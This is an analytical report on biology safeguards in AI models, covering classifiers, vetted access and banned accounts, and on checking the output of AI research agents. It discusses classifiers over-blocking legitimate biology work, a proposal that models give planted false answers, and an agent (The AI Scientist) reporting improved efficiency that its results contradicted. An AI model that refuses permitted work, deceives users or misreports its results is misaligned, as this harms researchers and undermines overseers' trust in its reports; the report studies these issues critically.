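Anthropic divides requests into clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely harmless and clearly harmless. The classifier is designed to block the first two categories. It also blocks some very likely harmless requests that fall close to the boundary, a band Anthropic calls the safety margin.

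Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 by how much it resembles restricted work. Most dangerous requests score above 70, but a few score only 55, so a cutoff of 70 would miss them. Lowering the cutoff to 50 adds a safety margin that catches them, but it also blocks every harmless request that scores between 50 and 70. Moving the cutoff reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. To reduce both, developers need a classifier that scores harmful and harmless requests further apart.

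When the classifier flags a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead. This fallback inconveniences a student with an innocent question less than a refusal would, and it denies an attacker the strongest model's help. It protects the public only if the weaker model cannot give dangerous help itself.

### The block on biology in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology requests. In its assessments, the company had found that the model outperformed experts on some very complex biological tasks and could significantly help a malicious user. It started with a very broad classifier so that people in other fields could use the model at once, rather than delaying the release for weeks or months to refine the classifier. At launch, flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, according to the health-industry outlet HLTH (2026).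 By August they went to Opus 5.

Anthropic expected the block to frustrate people with legitimate biology questions. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers, rather than biologists, when they learned that the system would reroute questions about biological and chemical research and cybersecurity. The block also affected patients and students. The August update was meant to unblock questions about symptoms, blood tests and school biology, among others.

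For that update, announced on 7 August, Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

The figure probably overstates the benefit to working scientists. Fable 5 still handed over requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Most of the 850 requests freed in the example would therefore come from patients, students and clinicians, and a virologist might notice little change. In an August announcement for academic and nonprofit laboratories, Anthropic told biology and chemistry researchers they would have to keep using its Opus models for now.

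A fall in fallbacks is also not evidence of safety by itself, since switching the classifier off would eliminate them. Assessing safety requires knowing the share of harmful requests that the classifier misses. Anthropic says in its announcement that the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no rate for either version. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier got better at telling requests apart, as Anthropic reports, or whether the company also accepted more risk. A detailed account of what a classifier misses would help attackers, but a single overall rate, measured by an outside tester, would reveal much less.

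Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and, in November, Fable 5.2. The product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, and that only vetted organisations can use Mythos. It does not list the biology subjects that Fable 5.2 restricts or name the model that takes over, so it is unclear from the page whether the August rules still apply.

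On the page's benchmark of agents doing scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to the safeguards. The gap is small, but it would be small even with strict safeguards if few of the tasks involved restricted subjects. The page gives a protein design score for Mythos 5.2 but none for Fable 5.2, which suggests that the public model's safeguards still interfere with at least some molecular design.

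### A thousand harmless requests for each harmful one

Even an accurate classifier flags mostly harmless requests, because harmful ones are so rare. Take 10 million requests, and suppose that 1 in 100,000 is harmful. The classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. (All these numbers are invented for illustration.)

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 9,999,900 |
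| Flagged | 99 | 99,999 |
| Let through | 1 | 9,899,901 |

The classifier blocks about 1,000 harmless requests for each harmful one it catches. Even if it caught all 100 harmful requests, the ratio would still be 1,000 to 1. Reducing false positives would help much more. Cutting the false positive rate by 85%, from 1% to 0.15%, would lower the ratio to about 150 to 1. A ratio of 1 to 1 would require a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000.

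Whether 1,000 wrongly blocked requests for each harmful one stopped is too many depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. If a wrongly blocked request wastes an hour, the classifier wastes about 1,000 hours for each harmful request it stops. That loss is easy to justify if it prevents an outbreak, but hard to justify if the request would have led to no actual harm, which is probably true of most harmful requests. Nobody knows how many would lead to harm, so careful people can disagree about where to put the cutoff.

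The calculation also leaves out how unevenly false positives are spread across users. If every harmless question had a 1% chance of being blocked, a person who asked 20 a day would have an 18% chance of at least one block that day. In practice, a teacher may go months without one, while a researcher who studies how viruses enter cells may trigger the classifier all day, because the whole subject is close to what the classifier is meant to block. The people most affected are often those who work on vaccines, antidotes and outbreaks.

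### Checking the user instead of the request

A classifier works only from the text. Vetted access adds information such as who the user is, where they work and who supervises them. OpenAI relies on it most heavily for GPT-Rosalind, its model for the life sciences. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced the model in April for business customers in the United States, and in September OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide. An applicant must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have rules and oversight to prevent misuse, and restrict the model to approved people in a secure environment.

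OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-5.5 in June. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes how its safeguards differ from those of OpenAI's flagship models. OpenAI trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, but still to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI also chose not to run the automated monitors that block unsafe answers from its flagship models as they appear.

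OpenAI does most of its checking before and after a conversation. Before granting access, it asks whether the applicant has a credible use for the model and can control who uses it, and it verifies that private organisations are genuine. After granting access, it looks for signs of misuse with safety classifiers, account information and, in some cases, specialists who review high-risk activity. If it finds any, it can ask the customer for an explanation, or it can narrow or withdraw access.

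The rarity of harmful requests supports this design. Suppose vetting reduced them from 1 in 100,000 requests to 1 in a million. The same classifier would then block about 10,000 harmless requests for each harmful one, and probably more, since professional biologists ask more borderline questions. Reviewing an account over weeks also reveals more than judging one request, because a reviewer can compare the questions with the project the customer described.

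However, monitoring after the fact cannot take back an answer a user has already read. If a vetted organisation employs one malicious person, or someone steals a password, the model's own refusals are the only barrier. OpenAI therefore requires customers to control logins strictly, guard against misuse by insiders and revoke access for people who no longer need it. The system card rates the model's biological and chemical capability as "High" but below "Critical" on OpenAI's scale. It does not give the number of applicants the company turned away or later cut off, so readers cannot judge how strict the checks are in practice.

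Anthropic's counterpart is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The company loosens the biology safeguards for these users but does not remove them. By contrast, Anthropic described in an earlier safety document how it exempted some users from its classifiers altogether after manually checking their organisation's legitimacy, compliance and information security.

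The scheme has widened within a few months. In June, only selected biology researchers and the partners in Anthropic's security project, Glasswing, could use Mythos 5. In August, the company was working with the US government to set up access for life scientists. The AI vendor IntuitionLabs described the scheme as invite-only when Mythos 5.1 came out in September. Life scientists can now apply for access, according to the page for Mythos 5.2.

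| | Claude Fable 5 after August | Claude Mythos 5.2 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The public | Vetted organisations | Approved organisations |
| Professional biology | Goes to a weaker model | Allowed, with looser safeguards | Allowed, except for help with weapons |
| Blocking as answers appear | Yes | Not specified | No |
| Later monitoring | Bans after investigation | Data kept for 30 days by default | Classifiers, account signals, some specialist review |

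Monitoring has drawbacks for scientists too. A drug company may not want an AI developer to keep its unpublished molecules for 30 days, and the Copenhagen team's worry about what had happened to its work on jumbotrons shows how quickly researchers can lose trust. Anthropic is preparing a system that would run the automated monitoring on data stored with the customer.

### Researchers without access

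Both companies mainly vet organisations. A pharmaceutical firm already has lawyers, security staff and a biosafety committee to describe in its application. A small university laboratory may do equally valuable work but have no staff to manage access controls, and an independent researcher may have no institution to vouch for them. OpenAI limits an earlier scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. On the scheme's page, OpenAI also acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers with beneficial projects.

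A researcher in Nigeria has described encountering that friction while seeking help with a vaccine against Lassa fever, a viral disease that had resurged in the country. The federal government had called for vaccines, and the researcher's laboratory, which works on vaccines that use phages (viruses that infect bacteria), wanted help with a computational design based on the strains circulating in Nigeria. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the request as sensitive and limited what they would provide, but a model from another developer helped.

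This is one person's account, and it does not give the exact requests or model versions, or mention an application for vetted access. A biosecurity specialist might defend the restrictions, because the classifiers are supposed to catch detailed work on a dangerous virus. But the case exposes two problems. First, diseases such as Lassa fever mostly affect poorer countries, where fewer laboratories can meet a large company's security requirements. Second, when one developer answers requests that two others decline, the restrictions may delay honest users without keeping the information from dishonest ones. The second problem matters less when the restricted models are much more capable than the alternatives, which is the situation Anthropic had in mind when it blocked biology in Fable 5.

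OpenAI has tried to reach some of these groups. Its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offers sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind for developers of defences against outbreaks, and accepts applications from anywhere. Partners include the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds epidemic vaccines, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States. A vaccine laboratory in Nigeria could apply, but it would have to satisfy OpenAI that it can manage access safely.

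Governments can also block access to a model. Anthropic's customers lost access to Mythos 5 for a time because of export controls, and the company restored it for a set of US organisations once the government approved. A laboratory that builds a project around a vetted model risks losing access this way, regardless of its own record.

### The accounts that Anthropic banned

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for biology that could support weapons development. The company banned the accounts but withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries. It said they were working scientists and that it was not alleging they intended harm.

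In the first case, the classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application for research that would make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more harmful. Anthropic investigated further because the application described civilian scientists but the work was to take place at a military institute. In the second case, a researcher used thousands of messages over several weeks to plan experiments on bird flu. All the messages went to Anthropic's weakest class of models, and the company judged that the help was mostly clerical.

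Claude gave more help in the other three cases. Opus 5 took roughly an hour to draft a complete grant application about a group of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifier let it through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely for stated medical purposes, and the classifier seldom intervened. Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from getting help with known weapons of catastrophic potential, so it did not cover new compounds that might become painkillers or poisons.

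The Fox Business headline *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* fits the first case best. In most of the others, Claude answered and Anthropic banned the account later. The stated reason for banning the two toxin researchers was that they had used Claude from a region where Anthropic does not offer it, which is not evidence of a weapons programme.

Anthropic concludes that a classifier alone cannot both enable the benefits and prevent the harm, because it cannot reliably detect intent in technical work. The company argues that the most advanced biology capabilities can be offered safely only to trusted users. The five cases support the first claim well. In each, the text alone was compatible with ordinary science, and information about institutions, funding and behaviour raised the investigators' concern. The cases are weaker support for the second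 claim, because they come from one company, which selected them, and outsiders cannot check them. State-backed scientists with credible institutions might also be among the applicants best able to pass a paperwork check.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversaries. It found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential.

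### Wrong answers on purpose

Zhang and colleagues suggested that a model could answer a dangerous request with a plausible falsehood instead of refusing. This could hinder an attacker more than a refusal would. An attacker who is refused loses a few seconds and knows to look elsewhere, while one who believes a convincing falsehood could lose weeks of work and a supply of materials. Novices in Active Site's laboratory trial often acted on bad choices of materials without noticing. Attackers who knew that a model might give false answers would also have to doubt its true ones, so the policy could deter even people it never deceived. Bans also do not always last, and in the chikungunya case the operator of the service regained access within days.

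It is hard to know whom to deceive. In the earlier example, the classifier flagged about 1,000 harmless requests for each harmful one, so lying to everyone it flagged would deceive about 1,000 honest people for each attacker. Developers could lie only in response to the most blatant requests, where false positives should be rarer. But even if the classifier wrongly flagged only 1 in 100,000 harmless requests, half of the people deceived would be innocent. Human review does not remove the problem either. Anthropic's team read long records of five projects and still did not claim to know that the scientists meant harm.

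An honest user who is refused an answer can ask a colleague, but one who receives a planted error doesn't know to do so. An emergency doctor who asks about a poison might then give the wrong treatment, and a vaccine team might spend a year on a design that can't work. In chemistry, a planted error could also injure bystanders, such as a would-be attacker's neighbours.

Lying to some users would also harm those the model never deceived. Once a company admits that its model sometimes lies about biology, every biologist has to wonder whether a surprising answer is a discovery, an ordinary mistake or a deliberate lie. A company that kept the policy secret would avoid this until somebody found out, and the policy would then be harder to explain. Developers would also be training a model to produce confident falsehoods on demand in the same subjects where they are trying to prevent accidental ones.

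Planted errors would also be less effective at deterring trained scientists, who could do the most with a correct answer and are the most likely to spot a mistake. The error would have to ruin the work without being noticed, and the rest of the reply would have to contain nothing useful. Models would probably struggle to meet these conditions, given how poorly they control their accidental errors.

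For a public model, these costs clearly outweigh the likely benefit. The proposal is easier to defend for a single account after human investigators have confirmed a threat, but that is a decision for law enforcement, not a chatbot setting. An open refusal or a visible fallback can also stop an honest person by mistake, but that person knows it happened and can respond.

### When a safeguard allows the answer

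Classifiers and vetting cannot show whether an allowed answer is true. The man with bromide poisoning may have asked what looked like an everyday question about diet. Since the August update, more such questions reach Fable 5 instead of a weaker model. This should improve answers on average, but any one answer may still lack a necessary warning.

Vetted scientists get fuller answers, but those answers can still be wrong. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% on OpenAI's test of predicting how changes to real laboratory procedures affect the result, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. A model that refuses less also attempts more of the hard, specialised questions, where errors are more likely and harder to spot. The weeks of security checks assess the researcher and not the model's accuracy, though a researcher who has passed them might reasonably feel more inclined to trust the model.

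Fallback can make a legitimate user's answer worse, by an amount that depends on the task and the pair of models. On the scientific research test on Anthropic's page, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Opus 5.5 scored 58.7%, so switching from the first to the second could make answers considerably worse, though the page does not say that Opus 5.5 is the fallback. The weaker model may also be more likely to miss a caveat, and its prose may read just as smoothly.

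A person in a chat can see the switch and take it into account, but it is easier to overlook in a long agent run. Suppose the agent studying chilled plants looks up a protein that resembles a known toxin, and the classifier sends that one step to the weaker model. If the weaker model gets the protein's function wrong, later steps by the stronger model build on the mistake, and the final report looks like the work of one system. If a laboratory had tested the agent's accuracy on unrestricted questions, it would have measured the stronger model, not the one that handled this step. IntuitionLabs advises researchers to record exactly which model answered, when, and whether a fallback occurred, and to repeat any analysis that matters.

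Restrictions can also lead people to choose a model because it does not refuse, rather than for its accuracy. The Nigerian researcher got a vaccine design from the only one of three systems that helped fully, but that help was not evidence that the system was accurate. The next step for the design is laboratory evaluation.

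## Validation and expert review

A laboratory experiment is the strongest check on most claims in biology and chemistry, but experiments are too slow to test every claim an agent makes. Faster checks can remove many weak claims first. A program can compare a sentence with its cited source in seconds, and a statistician can often test a finding on a second dataset within days.

### Comparing a sentence with its source

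An automatic verifier reads a sentence and the passage it cites, then scores how likely the passage is to support the sentence. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable these scores are. They collected answers from four open models, with and without the literature agents OpenScholar and PaperQA2, and ran five verifiers on them. The share of citations rated unsupported ranged from about 3% with the most lenient verifier to up to 18% with the strictest.

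Much of that difference came from false alarms. On a human-labelled test set, the strictest verifier passed only 25% of the supported citations. The most lenient passed 90% of them, but also passed 46% of the unsupported ones. When one verifier flagged a citation, another passed it 60% to 80% of the time. An agent's "unsupported citation rate" therefore means little without the name of the verifier.

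Goo and colleagues' solution is to keep an imperfect verifier and use human labels to choose its cutoff. Suppose people have found 99 unsupported citations. The verifier scores each one from 0 to 1, where a low score means that support is unlikely. Someone sorts the scores from lowest to highest, takes the 90th as the cutoff, and flags every new citation that scores at or below it. In general, the cutoff is the score at position

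*k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up*

where n is the number of labelled unsupported citations and α is the share of bad citations the user is willing to miss. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 90.

If a new unsupported citation comes from the same mix as the 99 already scored, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions among theirs. Ninety of those positions are at or below the cutoff, so the method has at least a 90% chance of catching it. This holds however bad the verifier is. A bad verifier only raises the cutoff, so people must review more sound citations. With 25 labelled examples and a 90% target, a simple percentile caught 85%, while the rule corrected for small samples caught 92%.

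The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that new bad citations resemble the labelled ones. Goo and colleagues set their cutoff using easy-to-reject passages, which came from the right paper but did not answer the question. Real miscitations are often on topic but do not support the specific claim. On harder examples of this kind, the cutoff meant to catch 90% of bad citations caught only 37%, and one meant to catch 98% caught 61%. In a report with 20 such citations, the 90% cutoff would miss about 13 instead of 2.

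Setting the cutoff with harder examples restores the guarantee, but reviewers then have to check more citations that are sound. A laboratory also has to find those examples. If 5% of an agent's citations are unsupported, it would have to read about 2,000 citations to collect 99 unsupported ones. The reported workload, about 3 flags per 100 citations for OpenScholar and 6 for PaperQA2, is also optimistic because it comes from the cutoff set with easier examples.

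A verifier checks whether the cited sources support a claim, which doesn't establish that the claim is true. Goo and colleagues applied theirs to medical studies with known yes-or-no conclusions, and its verdicts matched those conclusions barely more often than chance. Chatbots' claims about bixonimania would pass if they cited the preprints, which did describe the fictitious disease. The method also can't detect a contrary study that the agent never cited.

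### Following a claim back to its evidence

An audit trail records where each claim came from. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that most existing records are the wrong kind, because they list the searches and code an agent ran without linking each claim to its evidence. They describe how the chemistry agent ChemCrow planned correct syntheses but attributed the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials. A log of actions would show only that the agent had retrieved those papers, while a link to the exact passage would let a chemist see that the catalyst was wrong.

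Such mistakes are easy to make because many search tools rank papers by similarity, and a paper showing that a treatment fails to relieve a symptom uses almost the same words as one showing that it works.

Rasheed and colleagues propose judging an agent by four measures:

- **Provenance coverage:** how many of the claims have recorded evidence.
- **Provenance soundness:** whether that evidence supports them.
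- **Contradiction transparency:** whether the report shows conflicting evidence.
- **Audit effort:** how much work a reader has to do to check.

Coverage, the share of statements linked to a source, is the easiest measure to do well on and the least informative on its own. Kosmos links every statement to code or a paper, yet experts rejected about a fifth of the statements they checked.

A trail can also preserve the original objective. In one case that Rasheed and colleagues recount, The AI Scientist was supposed to reduce the computation needed for training without losing accuracy. Accuracy rose, but so did the computation, and the agent still reported improved training efficiency. An AI reviewer that checks only whether the paper is consistent would miss this, but a reviewer that could compare the results with the original objective would have a good chance of seeing it.

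These measures are a proposal, and the best evidence for keeping records comes from simpler records. In the test by Luo and colleagues, an AI detector was much better at finding faults when it had logs and code. Records that link each claim to its supporting passages might help more, unless the model that made the mistake also chose the passages.

### How repeated testing produces false findings

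A finding can be due to chance even when the analysis behind it is correct and the text reports it accurately. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. If its tests detect 80% of real effects (80% power) and report an effect for 5% of the false hypotheses (a 5% threshold), it would report 80 true findings and 45 false ones, so 64% of its findings would be true.

The agent could also analyse each false hypothesis in 20 ways, for example by changing which samples it excludes, and report any positive result. If the analyses are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The number of false findings would then rise from 45 to 577.

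| | True findings | False findings | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test per hypothesis | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 20 tries per false hypothesis | 80 | 577 | 12% |
| After one fresh test of each finding | 64 | 29 | 69% |
| After a second fresh test | 51 | 1 | 97% |

The example assumes that power stays at 80%, but extra tries would also find some of the 20 true effects that the first test missed. Even if they found all 20, only 15% of the findings would be true. Analyses of the same data usually overlap, so 20 of them produce fewer false findings than 20 independent tries would. But an agent such as Kosmos runs far more than 20 analyses.

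One fresh test removes 95% of the false findings, which is the best trade-off in the table, but it works only if the analyst fixes the method in advance. If the analyst instead made another 20 tries at each false finding, the share of findings that are true would reach only about 15%. Fresh tests also discard real effects, and about half of the original 100 are gone after two tests.

New data do not remove a bias that they share with the original data. If a laboratory always processes chilled plants in the morning and unchilled ones in the afternoon, repeating the experiment will reproduce any effect of the time of day. A null model, such as the random gene sets in the outside audit of Kosmos, takes less work than collecting new data, but it too mainly helps rule out chance results.

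### Trying to prove the claim wrong

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026), two agents analysed the same US health survey. One was told to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other was told to find no link. Both had to use defensible methods, but they could choose which people to include, what to adjust for and how to construct the depression score.

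Both agents succeeded. The first found that the depression score was 0.045 points lower for every extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D, with a 95% interval from 0.023 to 0.068 lower. The second agent's estimate on the same scale was 0.005 points higher, with an interval from 0.050 lower to 0.060 higher.

The two agents' estimates are compatible, since the first lies inside the second's interval, although Fa and Culjak call the conclusions conflicting. The second agent reported no effect partly because its analysis was less precise. The effect is also tiny on a questionnaire scored up to 27 points. Still, a reader with only one of the reports would form a much firmer view than the data justify.

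Fa and Culjak want agents to look for ways a claim could fail. For example, vitamin D and mood might be linked only because outdoor exercise raises one and improves the other. An agent could compare people who exercise equally, or check whether vitamin D also "predicts" something it cannot affect, which would suggest that some other difference between the people explains the link. Researchers under pressure to publish often skipped such checks because they took time. An agent can run them with almost no effort, so Fa and Culjak argue that a result is incomplete without the best attempt to refute it.

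Requiring a claim to survive testing is a good standard, but an agent can meet it by choosing tests that are unlikely to expose errors. Running many strict tests, on the other hand, will lead it to reject some true claims. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of failing a true claim, the claim will fail at least one of them 64% of the time.

POPPER, a system that Huang and colleagues published in 2025, addresses the risk that running many tests will produce a false positive. It derives a series of tests from a hypothesis and converts each result into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no effect. It then multiplies the e-values, so results of 4 and 6 give 24. When there is no effect, the running product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however many tests POPPER runs and whenever it stops. In a comparison with bioinformaticians with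 doctoral training, POPPER validated hypotheses about as well in much less time.

POPPER works only with existing databases, though. In one of its errors, an agent found a statistical link between a genetic variant and a gene's activity in a type of white blood cell, and wrongly concluded that the variant regulated the gene. More analysis of the same kind of data may never expose such a mistake. Fa and Culjak therefore regard agents' findings from existing data as hypotheses until someone tests them in an experiment. For vitamin D, the experiment would mean giving supplements to people chosen at random.

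### Robin and a drug for failing eyesight

Robin, an earlier agent from the team behind Kosmos, searched for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. The retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells behind the retina, clears away debris by engulfing it, a process called phagocytosis. Robin predicted from the literature that drugs that increase phagocytosis could help patients.

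*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) describes two rounds of experiments. People tested ten of the candidate molecules on retinal cells, and Robin analysed the data and identified one that blocks an enzyme called ROCK. Robin used the results to propose more candidates, and the best in the second round was ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug that also blocks ROCK. Human researchers did all the physical work, while Robin chose the hypotheses and experiments and analysed the data.

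*Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026) reports that cells treated with ripasudil engulfed 1.89 times as much as control cells given only DMSO, a common drug solvent. The control makes it unlikely that the solvent caused the increase. Human analysts also reached Robin's conclusions from the raw data, which guards against a coding error like the mix-up of mice in the Kosmos audit.

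Robin's explanation for the effect is less certain than the effect itself. Robin suggested measuring gene activity, and the first ROCK blocker increased the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells. But this increase may not be what causes the extra engulfing. A direct test would be to disable ABCA1 and check whether the drug still increases engulfing.

It is still unknown whether ripasudil would help patients. Tests on cells in a dish can't show whether it slows the loss of sight, whether enough of it reaches the back of the eye, or whether years of extra engulfing would do harm. Nature Asia reports that Robin's developers say the treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. Ripasudil's use in glaucoma provides some evidence about safety but none that it works for this disease.

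Robin's developers estimate that it cut the thinking time in one cycle of discovery from about 900 hours to under two, but the cells used in the experiments still took as long to grow. As ideas become quicker to produce, finding out which ones are right takes up a larger share of a discovery's time and cost.

### Co-Scientist and leukaemia

Google's Co-Scientist also uses several cooperating agents. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) asked it to find existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists chose five of its 30 top-ranked candidates. The team tested them on leukaemia cell lines (cancer cells that laboratories keep growing indefinitely) and, for comparison, on TK6, a line of blood cells without this leukaemia. Three of the five reduced the viability of the leukaemia cells.

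Binimetinib, an approved melanoma drug, was the most potent. Its IC₅₀, the concentration that inhibits cells by half, was as low as 2 nanomolar (nM) in three of the four leukaemia lines and much higher in TK6. Yet binimetinib had already had limited success in a mid-stage trial in heavily treated patients whose leukaemia had a particular mutation, which shows that potency in cell tests may not carry over to patients.

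Co-Scientist proposed giving the drug to newly diagnosed patients instead. This is a new hypothesis, which the cell tests neither confirm nor rule out. Elsewhere, Gottweis and colleagues credit Co-Scientist with identifying frail, heavily treated patients as a suitable group, but they do not explain in that passage how this fits with the trial.

In a harder test, Co-Scientist had to generate a list of drugs without expert help, choosing only those with no earlier laboratory evidence of working against this leukaemia. Experts picked three from the list, and only KIRA6 had a clear effect.

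| Cell line | IC₅₀ of KIRA6 |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 nM |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 nM |
| TK6 (comparison) | 180 nM |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 nM |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 nM |

The trade report on both systems says that KIRA6 killed leukaemia cells at concentrations up to 18 times lower than those that harm healthy cells. This is true of KG-1a, but in HL-60 and MOLM-13 the drug was five to ten times less potent than in the comparison cells (TK6), so a dose strong enough to treat those cancers might harm healthy cells first. Gottweis and colleagues suggest that KIRA6 works best on primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells, but they formed that explanation after seeing the results from four cell lines, so it needs testing on others. TK6 is also only one kind of cell, so these results don't show whether the drug would harm a patient's liver, heart or healthy bone marrow.

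Researchers tested drugs for liver scarring on more realistic material, organoids, which are small clusters of human cells that imitate some features of the liver. Co-Scientist had suggested three types of drug that alter how cells switch genes on and off. Two types reduced scarring without poisoning the cells, and one of the effective drugs, vorinostat, is already approved in the US to treat a type of cancer. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* calls both types excellent candidates but says that AI-generated hypotheses need rigorous experiments and careful review by scientists. Organoids have little or no blood supply or immune system, and they cannot show whether a patient's liver recovers.

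In a different kind of test, researchers asked Co-Scientist to explain how certain mobile pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Its top hypothesis matched a result that a laboratory had found but not yet published, so the system could not have copied a published answer. However, the laboratory had already identified a worthwhile question.

These experiments show that some of the predictions hold in cells. They are weaker evidence that the AI chose well, because many cancer drugs kill cells in a dish. To measure the AI's contribution, researchers would need to compare its choices with drugs that oncologists chose without it, or with drugs picked at random from the same list.

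### What specialists catch and what they accept

The oncologists approved all eight single drugs above for testing, but four of the drugs had little or no effect on the leukaemia cells. Expert review removes implausible ideas, but plausible ones can still be wrong, and experts often disagree about quality. When specialists ranked the outputs of four AI systems on 11 research problems from 1 (best) to 4, Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, compared with the 2.5 expected from random ranking.

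Researchers can measure whether specialists catch errors only if they know which answers are wrong, so *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used planted errors. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and 12 of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. With a correct suggestion, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. With a wrong one, accuracy fell to about 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for the most experienced. Even the most experienced radiologists accepted many errors they were qualified to catch.

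Explaining an AI model's prediction may not help experts much when the prediction is wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with respiratory failure. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its prediction, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI.

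Both experiments used images and short diagnoses, so the percentages do not carry over to a biologist reading a 20-page report. A report gives the reader more to check, including passages and code, but this material also makes a wrong conclusion look better supported. The highlighted X-rays are a reason not to rely on audit trails alone, since a link to the evidence helps only readers who open it and judge the evidence independently.

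Experts have limited time for that kind of reading. Checking every claim in an average Kosmos report would take about a working week at half an hour per claim, and redoing a data analysis can take much longer than half an hour. FDA employees also complained about the time it took to check Elsa's answers.

Checking a random sample of a report's claims is faster than checking all of them, but it can leave most of the errors undetected. Suppose 20 of 100 claims are wrong and an expert checks ten at random. The expert has about a 90% chance of finding at least one error, which is enough to show that the report is unreliable, but finds only two of the 20 on average. A team that intends to act on a report should also check every claim its next experiment depends on.

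Reviewers need the right expertise as much as they need time. In the NASA microphone example, a specialist caught the error. A report that combines genetics, statistics and clinical medicine may need three reviewers, one for each field, and all three can still miss an error where two fields overlap.

Teams can organise review so that experts are less likely to defer to the agent. An expert can write down what the data show before reading the agent's interpretation, much as the experts did in the developers' audit of Kosmos. A team can also plant a few known errors in the reports it sends for review and count how many the reviewers catch. If they miss most of them, their approval of the other claims is weak evidence that those claims are correct.

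### Rules for regulators and journals

In January 2025, the FDA published *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, a draft framework for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The framework ties the amount of checking to the model's intended job, called the context of use. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) describes a seven-step process. The company defines its question, the context of use and the risk. It then plans how to establish that the model is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate.

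The risk depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. Suppose a model predicts which trial participants can safely go home after a dose. If the company relies on the prediction alone, an error could leave someone without help during a dangerous reaction, so the company would need strong evidence that the model is accurate. If every participant stays overnight anyway, weaker evidence might be enough.

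The draft covers laboratory and animal studies, clinical trials, manufacturing and monitoring after approval, but not drug discovery, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA unveils long-awaited guidance on AI use*. Robin's choice of ripasudil would therefore fall outside it. Excluding discovery is reasonable for a regulator, because a bad candidate should fail in later studies, but it means that nobody at the FDA checks the agent's reasoning at the stage where research agents do most of their work.

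At the end of June 2026, the agency's page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still called the framework a draft. In July, the FDA's drug centre added AI to its planned guidance for 2026, according to RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Makary, Walsh and the acting chief information officer have left, and that a former timetable for AI policy may slip, although the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, says AI remains a top priority. Under a presidential order, the FDA now uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI (FDA, 2026), so a search for its current documents needs to include both terms.

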